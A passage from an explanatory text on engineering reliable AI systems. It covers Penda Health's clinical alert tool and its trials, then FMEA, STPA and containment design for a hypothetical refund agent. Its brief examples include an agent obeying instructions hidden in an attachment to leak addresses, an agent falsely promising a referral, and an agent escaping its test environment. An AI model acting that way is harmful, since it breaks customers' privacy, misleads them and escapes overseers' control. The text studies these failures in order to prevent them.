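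A tool that raises so many alerts causes alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because most have turned out not to matter. Suppose the refund agent flagged 2,000 of its 10,000 daily requests for staff to check, and 50 of the flagged requests needed a different decision. An employee would open 40 flags for each one that mattered, and by the second week she would probably be closing them all unread, including the ones that mattered. Penda therefore could not simply replace its button with a pop-up for every comment.

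### Changing when and how the tool interrupts

Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. It checks every visit in the background and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

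Penda started with only red pop-ups. Testing showed that this left out many suggestions that were useful but did not justify an interruption, so Penda added the yellow bell. Clinicians also waited after each entry in case a warning appeared, and the green tick now shows them that they can carry on.

Deciding when to run the check was harder. Penda first tried running it when the patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. But if the check ran too early, it would flag problems in unfinished notes. After several attempts, Penda settled on running it whenever the clinician moves on from an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines.

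This created a new fault. A clinician might be halfway through typing her notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. To acknowledge it, she had to click outside the notes, which the software treated as finishing them. It sent the half-written notes to the model, which flagged them as incomplete with another red alert. Each part worked as designed, but together they could trap the clinician in a series of pointless warnings. Testers found the problem before release, and engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer counted as leaving a field.

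Penda also set the threshold for a red alert, mostly by giving the model definitions and examples of each colour in the prompt. Missing vital signs stayed red, because a clinician can't choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. The model also flagged gaps in the patient's history, and Korom and colleagues concede that these flags were not unreasonable. But to avoid them, Penda's clinicians would have had to change drastically how they write notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It accepted that the tool would miss some real gaps in order to keep clinicians reading the remaining alerts.

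Other problems appeared only when clinicians used the tool in working clinics. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes, for example, alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Staff who sat with clinicians at every clinic found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, and that its advice often came too late. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. It also chose its model partly for speed, preferring a quick answer to a more carefully reasoned one that arrived after the clinician had decided.

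On Arnstein's ladder, most of this was consultation: clinicians reported problems, and Penda's quality and IT teams decided what to do about them.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the visits of 57 clinicians who had the tool with those of 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. The difference is probably a typing error, since OpenAI's page gives 20,859 visits for one group where the paper gives 20,589.

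A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They also made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests. These are relative reductions, and errors remained common. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and about 49 per cent with it.

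Penda trained clinicians at the start of the first month, an induction period, but did not yet press them to use the tool. The fall in treatment errors that month was only 4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits in which the last check was still red in at least one category. It could do this for clinicians without the tool too, because the software ran silently during their visits. Both groups began at 35 to 40 per cent, so clinicians who saw the alerts were at first resolving hardly more problems than clinicians who didn't.

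Penda then recruited respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also improved before any alert appeared. The share of their visits whose first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while the share hardly changed among clinicians without the tool.

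A target like this can encourage people to aim for a green result rather than good care for the patient. The colours were somewhat related to quality. The physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended in red for treatment and 34 per cent of those that ended in green, which is still a high error rate for visits with a green tick.

There are other reasons for caution. Korom and most of his co-authors work for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. They also rated written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping, particularly in the history category. The extra work also made visits longer, typically about 16 minutes with the tool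 and 13 without.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer. Patients' answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 per cent compared with 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they got the prescription they wanted.

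Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. In one, a young adult with chest pain died. The clinician did not have the tool, but the software was running silently and had produced several red alerts. In the other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The clinician had the tool, and the model had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. This happened early in the induction period, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

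### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a stricter test that followed almost immediately, a cluster-randomised trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, with each officer's patients forming one cluster. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

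The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds here are failures divided by non-failures, and a ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with the tool. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure. A large benefit is also unlikely, because the estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

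Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio favors the tool. The trial's statistical model estimates the tool's effect while allowing each clinic and each clinical officer a different underlying failure rate. This adjustment can reverse the direction of a result if the tool was used more where treatment fails more often. The invented figures below show how.

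| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) |

The tool does better in each clinic and worse in the total because most of its patients came from clinic A, where more treatments fail with or without it. The real trial had a similar imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. With only about six clinical officers per clinic, a few busy ones could easily cause this imbalance. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give failure counts for each clinic, so the mix of clinics is a likely but not established explanation. Differences between individual officers could have the same effect.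 The raw gap is also too small to be evidence of harm.

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes the result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio. The tool's group had eight more patients with treatment failures, though readers could easily take the figure to mean that it had fewer.

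When physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record were about 70 per cent higher with the tool. They also judged the advice in 1,000 red alerts, and considered it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Human review is a common safeguard against bad AI advice, but in this trial the clinicians more often erred by neglecting good advice. This may be partly because the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

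Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to NPR, finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Catching a few cases like this among thousands of colds could make the tool well worth its four cents per patient, even if the overall failure rate changed too little for a trial to detect.

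The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but halving failures was a lot to expect from a tool whose advice clinicians fully followed a fifth of the time. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of some treatments, such as those for high blood pressure. These are good reasons not to dismiss the tool, but better notes are not evidence that patients are healthier.

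### Whether involvement made the difference

Watching and listening to clinicians changed when the check ran, what counted as red and how quickly the answer had to arrive. A team working only from benchmark scores would probably have missed most of these changes. How much the clinicians' involvement improved care is much less clear. Both studies compared clinicians who had the finished tool with clinicians who had none. Neither tested a version that engineers had designed alone, so the results cannot separate the benefit of involving clinicians from the benefit of the model.

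The improvement after the induction period doesn't show whether the clinicians' input made the tool work better, either. Within a few weeks, Penda fixed faults, sped up the software, coached clinicians and ranked them against their peers, while the clinicians were also getting used to the tool. Any of these could account for much of the fall in unresolved alerts. To isolate the effect of the clinicians' input, Penda would have to randomise clinicians between a version shaped by their colleagues and one that was not. Few clinics would want to give half their staff a tool with known annoyances. The retailer could run such an experiment more easily, by giving half of its refund staff a review screen their colleagues had helped to design and the other half the engineers' original, then counting the wrong refunds each group let through.

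## Defining failure and finding the hazards

The retailer has collected requirements from seven groups, but it can't say how reliable the refund agent is until it decides what counts as a failure. Suppose the agent correctly declines a refund on a gift but mentions in its reply what the gift cost. An engineer who checks only the decision would record a success, while the refund staff would record a failure. The retailer also has to look for dangers that none of the seven groups mentioned. The two main engineering methods for this are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the parts of a system, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm.

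### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. A manager who reads that "the agent succeeded in 9,990 of 10,000 tests" learns little if she doesn't know whether a leaked address counted as a failure, or whether any of the test messages were in Spanish. The three also depend on each other. If the retailer adds privacy to its failure definition, somebody has to regrade the old test results, which is possible only if the team saved the agent's full replies and not just its decisions.

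*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a claim about robustness to name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the result that would count as a pass. For example, the retailer might claim that the agent makes the same decision in at least 98 of 100 test requests after a tester misspells one word in ten. Evidence about one kind of disturbance does not apply to another, so passing this test would not show how the agent behaves when the payment system is slow.

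### Writing the failure definition

A definition of failure for an agent should cover its actions as well as its answers. Pan and colleagues include policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, even where the final answer is right. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, likewise separates failures of behaviour from failures in the text an agent writes. Its examples of improper tool use include giving the right tool the wrong values, using a harmless tool where it is inappropriate, and trusting a tool's output without checking it. The refund agent would make these mistakes if it paid $400 instead of $40, looked up a neighbour's order to settle a dispute, or accepted a courier's "delivered" status despite the customer's photo of the broken parcel.

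The definition also has to say what happens when the agent doesn't decide. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. If every referral counted as a failure, developers could raise the agent's score by making it guess. But if every referral counted as a success, an agent that referred all 10,000 daily requests would have a perfect record and do no work. The retailer therefore needs a list of cases that the agent should refer, and a separate limit on needless referrals. An invented definition might read:

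- The agent succeeds if it pays the right amount once to the person entitled to it, declines for a reason in the current policy, or refers a case on the referral list with all the customer's evidence attached.
- Whatever the outcome, the agent fails if it opens records it doesn't need, tells the customer something false, or discloses something she has no right to know.
- A referral outside the list is a needless referral. The retailer counts these separately and allows them in up to 5 per cent of requests.

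A right answer reached for a wrong reason is harder to classify. The agent might misread the date of an order and pay a refund that was due anyway. Pan and colleagues would record a reasoning failure, because the same misreading could later produce a wrong decision. They also warn that the reasoning a language model writes out may not be what produced its answer, so graders can't rely on it. It seems more practical to record the misreading as an error, as Avižienis and colleagues define the term, that did not reach the customer. Graders could then judge it from the log of records and tools the agent used.

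Two graders can read the same definition differently. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models that included prompts in Hausa, had two graders assess 128 answers separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for clinical correctness but only 0.22 for harm. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. One grader had looked for harmful content, while the other had also counted answers that failed to tell a person in an emergency what to do. The researchers made the second reading a written rule, and acknowledge that settling the labels afterwards doesn't count as a new measurement of agreement. The retailer can find such differences with little effort by having two employees grade the same 50 conversations before testing starts.

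### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. Technical component failures occur in the model, the data, the document search or the supporting software, such as when the model misreads an order number. Operating-loop failures occur in the cycle of gathering information, deciding, acting and checking, even though each output looks plausible. For example, an agent might retry a payment without limit or refer a case to staff too late. Agent conduct failures occur when an agent exceeds its authority or breaks a rule about honesty, privacy or human oversight. Network and governance failures occur between agents or in the organisation around them, such as when one agent summarises a case for another and leaves out the key fact.

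One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a network route out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems, while the people running the test had weak oversight of it. The levels are mainly useful as a checklist. Machine learning engineers will easily think of many ways the model could be wrong, but may not notice that nobody is responsible for removing old policies from the document store.

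### Failure mode and effects analysis

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes how FMEA could apply to machine learning. Versions of the method differ in detail, but a typical analysis goes as follows:

1. Divide the system into parts or steps.
2. List the ways each can go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Write down the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
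4. Write down the likely causes and score how often the failure will occur from 1 to 10.
5. List the existing checks and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that nobody would notice before the harm was done.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Choose corrective actions, starting with the highest numbers, and score the failure mode again afterwards.

The table applies this to the refund agent. The levels and several of the general failure types come from Pan and colleagues, but the details and scores are invented.

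| Level and failure mode | Likely cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component: the agent asks for a photograph it already has | It can't open one phone maker's image format | The customer sends the picture again | Two copies of one picture in a conversation | Convert images on arrival | 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 |
| Operating loop: the agent pays twice | The payment tool times out after paying, and the agent retries | The retailer loses the price of the item | Two payments for one order | The payment system accepts each refund once | 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 |
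| Conduct: the agent promises a referral that it never made | The referral tool fails, and the model writes its usual closing line | The customer waits for a reply that never comes | Promises without a case number | Send the promise only after a case number exists | 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 |
| Conduct: the agent follows instructions hidden in an attachment and sends out thousands of home addresses | The agent has access to every customer's record | Serious and irreversible loss of privacy | One conversation opens many records | Limit access to the current customer's record | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 |
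| Network and governance: a second agent approves the first one's wrong refusals | Both use the same model and make the same mistakes | Customers lose money they are owed | The checker misses errors planted as a test | Staff check a random sample | 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 |

The last row shows why adding another AI agent as a checker can catch fewer errors than expected. If each agent missed one error in ten independently of the other, both would miss only one in a hundred. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the retailer can't just multiply the two rates.

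The occurrence scores are the least reliable numbers in the table. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) acknowledges that there was still little data on how agents fail in real use, and Pan and colleagues found the same shortage in 2026. Until the retailer has its own counts, a 2 for occurrence means only that the team expects the failure to be rare.

### Ranking failures by severity

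The leak of customers' addresses and the repeated request for a photograph have the same priority number, 60, but no sensible manager would treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equally urgent. If engineers made the leak slightly easier to detect, lowering its detection score from 3 to 2, its priority number would drop to 40 and it would rank below the photograph request.

The trouble comes from multiplying scores that only express an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. A leak of thousands of addresses may be many thousands of times worse than a repeated request for a photograph, yet it scores only a little over three times as high on this scale. Adding scores can also mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) discusses a formula for an agent's risk that adds 0.5 for each tool that can only read internal data and 5 for each tool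 that takes an irreversible action, such as a bank transfer. An agent with eleven harmless search tools therefore gets more points for its tools than an agent with one tool that can transfer money, so the paper replaces the sum with a bounded score.

A simple remedy is to rank failures by severity first and use occurrence and detection only to order those of similar severity. The leak then moves from joint third place to first, followed by the faulty checker, the double payment, the false promise and the photograph. Severity is best used to decide which failures need a control before release, while engineers make quick, minor fixes whenever they have time. A team that followed the order rigidly could spend a year on a nearly impossible catastrophe while thousands of customers resent a fault that takes an afternoon to fix.

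Broad classes are enough for this. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four from an American military safety standard and attaches a response to each. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff check a sample of marginal failures from time to time, and software handles negligible ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) decides a failure's class by considering how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice before the harm occurred. The paper describes its own ratings as illustrative and unvalidated.

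Raters often disagree about severity. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* reports that three radiologists graded the likely consequences of 572 wrong answers as low, moderate or high, with a kappa of only 0.18. AI models may be no more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models graded how much 171 omissions in clinical notes mattered and agreed on 66 per cent of them. Kappa was 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59 per cent agreement.

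The researchers then wrote a rubric with three grade definitions, worked examples and a four-step procedure. Two models each graded more severely with the rubric than either had without it, so the wording of a rubric can change how dangerous a system looks. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measured how closely three AI judges agreed on severity, using a scale similar to kappa. Agreement was 0.71 for statements about dosage, which are easy to recognise from particular words, but 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, both of which required clinical judgement. The retailer should therefore define its classes by things people can count, such as dollars lost and customers affected, and fix the definitions before anyone sees the test results.

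### Why average risk can mislead

Teams often want a single figure for risk. Pan and colleagues give a simple one:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Suppose, with invented figures, that one refund request in 200 goes slightly wrong and costs $10, and one in 10 million leads to a leak that costs $500,000. Each kind of failure has an expected cost of 5 cents per request, or $182,500 a year at 10,000 requests a day.

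The small mistakes and the leaks would look very different in the accounts. The small mistakes would cost close to $182,500 every year. The expected number of leaks is only 0.365 a year, so there is a 69 per cent chance of a year without one. In such a year, the average recorded severity would be $10 per failure, half the true figure of $20. In a year with one leak, it would be about $37. A manager who relied on last year's records would probably underestimate the risk by half, and feel confident because there had been no leak.

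Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few extreme values make up much of the total. Pan and colleagues say that severity commonly follows this pattern with AI agents, although they give no figures. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the largest possible loss. Even a correct average hides the size of individual losses, which matters because a small retailer might easily absorb $182,500 in minor mistakes but go bankrupt after one leak. The team should therefore report failures separately for each severity class, along with the largest loss the agent could cause before somebody stopped it.

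### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA to find accidents that can happen without any part breaking, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

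1. List the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. Turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition that prevents it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what can command each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions by asking of each command whether a hazard could arise if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early.
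4. Work out the loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why each unsafe action might occur, and revise the controls.

In the example of the customer with the cracked kettle, the loss is the $40 she is owed, and the hazard is a valid claim that nobody can pay any longer. The constraint is that a claim made in time must stay payable until somebody decides it. The control structure includes the agent, the refund staff, the payment system and the head of customer service, who sets the policy. The command to examine is "pay the refund". All the scenarios below are invented.

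| Check | Unsafe action | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody pays a valid claim | Staff approve it after the payment system's deadline |
| Incorrect | The agent pays $40 to a customer who paid $30 | The order tool returns the list price, as designed, and the agent takes it for the price paid |
| Mistimed | The agent pays before a small business has had 24 hours to object | The 24 hours start when the agent writes the notice, and the seller receives it the next day |
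| Out of sequence | The agent pays before it learns that staff have sent a new kettle | The records of replacements update overnight |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps paying after a manager suspends refunds | The suspension blocks new conversations but not open ones |
| Stopped too early | The agent refunds the kettle but not the return postage | It closes the case after one successful payment |

The payment can be absent even when an employee has approved the refund. The customer writes on day 29 of the 30 days allowed. Her photograph is blurred, so the agent correctly refers the case to staff. An employee reviews it on day 32 and approves the refund. The payment system then rejects the payment because the order is more than 30 days old, and the agent tells the customer that she was too late.

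The agent was right to ask for help, the employee made the right decision, and the payment system applied the rule it was given. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that STPA can find such cases. In the earlier example, the payment system's age limit stopped the outdated policy from doing damage. To meet the constraint, the retailer could make every part of the system count the 30 days up to the customer's first message.

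### What each method finds

FMEA would probably miss the deadline problem, because the analyst asks how each part might fail, and the payment system is working as designed when it refuses to refund a 32-day-old order. An analyst might still spot the problem using the version by Pan and colleagues, which covers the interfaces between parts. FMEA is better at finding the image format that the agent can't open, which an STPA analyst would reach only in the last step, if at all. FMEA also produces a ranking, whereas STPA produces a list of requirements with no estimate of which hazards are likely.

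In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a system that produces images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such systems, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and use by artists. FMEA produced failure modes with priority numbers, and STPA produced unsafe control actions with safety requirements. Both uncovered social and ethical risks, though neither was designed to. Each analysis of one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. She led all six analyses and three co-authors commented on them, so the study doesn't show whether another analyst would have found the same problems.

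STPA becomes laborious as systems grow. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The retailer could reasonably use FMEA for the whole agent and keep STPA for the few commands that are hard to undo, such as paying money and disclosing personal details.

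A language model can do some of the listing. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not have anticipated one of the hazards, that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Another item, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing feature rather than a hazard. They chose only three of the 50 for further work, so human judgement remained the bottleneck. Models are less dependable at scoring. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews such tools and reports that their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent and that people need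 to check them.

Studies that apply STPA to language models mostly find hazards in the connections between steps. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that reschedules meetings and emails the people involved. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and reading a calendar and sending an email are both ordinary actions. The analysis gives the developers a specific requirement that notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis, and finds hazards such as a report being emailed before validation errors are resolved.

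The best recent evidence on agreement comes from a study using FMECA, a version of FMEA that also formally ranks how critical each failure is. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) had eight experts draw up 14 failure modes for hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. Reviewers then separately assessed 36 summaries in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds, reaching moderate to substantial for identifying failure modes and good for scoring severity and detectability. This is encouraging after the low figures for radiologists, but the summaries concerned only four patients, and practice on similar material may explain some of the improvement.

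Boston and colleagues used fixed rules to assign severity, which avoided disagreement between raters. They ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on invented documents, some containing deliberate errors. The rules classed 10,210 findings as marginal and 243 as critical, so people had to investigate only about 2 per cent. But the monitoring could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the agent's stages fitted together hid the difference. The rules make sorting consistent, but they can't send a mistake to a person if the monitors miss it. Most of the researchers work for the company Reins AI, and they report no data from real use.

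None of these studies shows how many hazards the analysts missed. The retailer can estimate this roughly by having two teams work separately. If one finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's list. If it has also found half of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total, and the teams, which found 25 between them, missed about 5. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the same obvious hazards.

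## Designing the system so that a wrong output does little damage

Hazard analysis lists ways the refund agent can go wrong, but no prompt or training method will remove them all. The retailer therefore has to design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little harm. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The restrictions belong outside the model. The model will usually, but not always, follow a $100 refund limit written only in its prompt, so the payment system should enforce the limit regardless of what the model writes.

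### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege is the principle of giving each program only the access its job requires. An agent that can open only the current customer's records can't leak thousands of home addresses, but it also can't handle a gift returned without a receipt the way refund staff do, by finding the original buyer's order. The retailer could build a separate tool that reports only whether a matching order exists, though this would take some engineering time and widen access slightly. Permissions tend to fail because they have gaps or nobody keeps them up to date. An access rule protects only the operations it covers, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and a manager who widens access for the December rush may forget to narrow it in January.

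Limiting how much the agent can pay out caps the loss from a single mistake or a burst of them. Suppose it can pay at most $100 per refund and $25,000 an hour. If a fault made it approve everything, the retailer would lose no more than $25,000 an hour. But a customer who is owed $300 has to wait for an employee, and valid refunds might reach the hourly limit on a busy day after Christmas. The limits also don't prevent $10 mistakes, which can continue for years and add up to a large sum.

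Mistakes also do less damage if somebody can undo them. The 24-hour delay on refunds charged to small businesses gives the seller time to reverse a mistake, but it makes the customer wait and helps only if the seller reads the notice in time. The retailer may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but it can't take back a home address that a stranger has seen, so disclosures need tighter permissions than payments.

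### Checks, fallbacks and circuit breakers

Validation means that ordinary software checks a proposed action before it takes effect. The easiest checks are of form, such as whether the amount is a number and the order exists. *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking the work that agents pass to each other, stresses that a well-formed output can still break a rule about prices, payouts or authorisation. An instruction to refund $60 for a $40 kettle is well formed, so the software should also compare the refund with the price paid.

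Abdelkader and colleagues propose similar checks on what goes into a model. Their design rejects unusable inputs and flags those that look unlike the training data. The simplest way to do this flagging is to pick out inputs for which the probability of the model's top answer falls below a threshold. The design then returns an explicit error code, so that other software doesn't treat a doubtful answer as a normal one. Checks like these reject some valid but unusual requests. They also miss cases where the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. A wrong decision, such as a refund of exactly $40 for a kettle that the customer dropped, can also satisfy every rule.

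When a check fails, the system needs something simpler to fall back on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. Swedish State Railways had two separately written programs controlling signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. The system was designed to disconnect if they disagreed, because backup procedures let the crew land safely without it.

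If the agent fails, the retailer could fall back on a web form that queues requests for staff. At five minutes each, 10,000 requests would take about 833 hours, so staff could not keep up for long and would need to know which requests to handle first. The form would also be useless if it depended on the same broken payment system as the agent, and it might not work if nobody had tested it for a year.

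A circuit breaker suspends an action when some measurement leaves its normal range. If the agent usually pays 300 refunds an hour, the breaker might suspend payments at 450. That would quickly stop a fault that caused a surge in refunds, but a product recall could also trip the breaker. A fault that added 50 wrong refunds an hour would not trip it, and at $40 each the retailer would lose $48,000 a day. The breaker needs other triggers, such as two payments for one order. Testers should break tools on purpose to see whether the breaker works.

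### The arithmetic of chains

The agent might need 20 steps to settle a complicated return, including reading the message, looking up the order, finding the policy and examining a photograph. Engineers call this a series system because the whole task succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. For the whole task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time.

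*Maat* treats this multiplication as only a rough guide because the steps are not independent. Later steps reuse earlier mistakes, so an invented discount becomes an incorrect invoice. However, the multiplication is exact if 99 per cent is each step's success rate when every earlier step was right. The reuse of mistakes still makes a failure more harmful and harder to spot. If the agent misreads the price at step 3, the payment, the email to the customer and the accounts will all contain the same wrong figure, and an employee who compares them will find no discrepancy.

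If 99 per cent is instead an average over good and bad inputs, the chance of a run without any failure could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if no two failures ever occurred in the same run, to 99 per cent, if failures always occurred together.

*Maat* recommends checking the work at each handover as well as at the end. Suppose a check after every step catches nine mistakes in ten and sends those cases to staff. Of 1,000 complicated returns, about 182 would contain a mistake without the checks. With the checks, about 165 of those would go to staff and about 17 would go through with a hidden mistake. Shortening the chain may be cheaper. If ordinary code can reliably do ten of the steps, the other ten will all succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

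A chain of agents also has no other route for information when one link fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents, over 29,000 runs. Agents arranged in a line or a hierarchy completed about 3 per cent of their tasks, while agents in a flat arrangement completed 53 per cent, because the evidence could reach its destination by another path. Of the failures, 21 per cent showed no immediate sign of trouble.

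### The arithmetic of redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, so that the system fails only if they all fail. Suppose two AI checkers review the agent's refunds, and each misses 2 per cent of the wrong ones. If they miss them independently, both will miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, such as an ambiguous sentence in the policy. The calculation becomes:

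misses by both = (0.3 × 0.02) + (0.7 × 0.02)² = 0.6% + 0.02% = 0.62%

Out of 10,000 wrong refunds, 62 would get past both checkers instead of 4. Adding a third checker with the same weakness would lower the number only to 60, because the shared causes account for nearly all the remaining misses. Keeping two checkers but halving the shared part from 30 to 15 per cent would lower it to 33.

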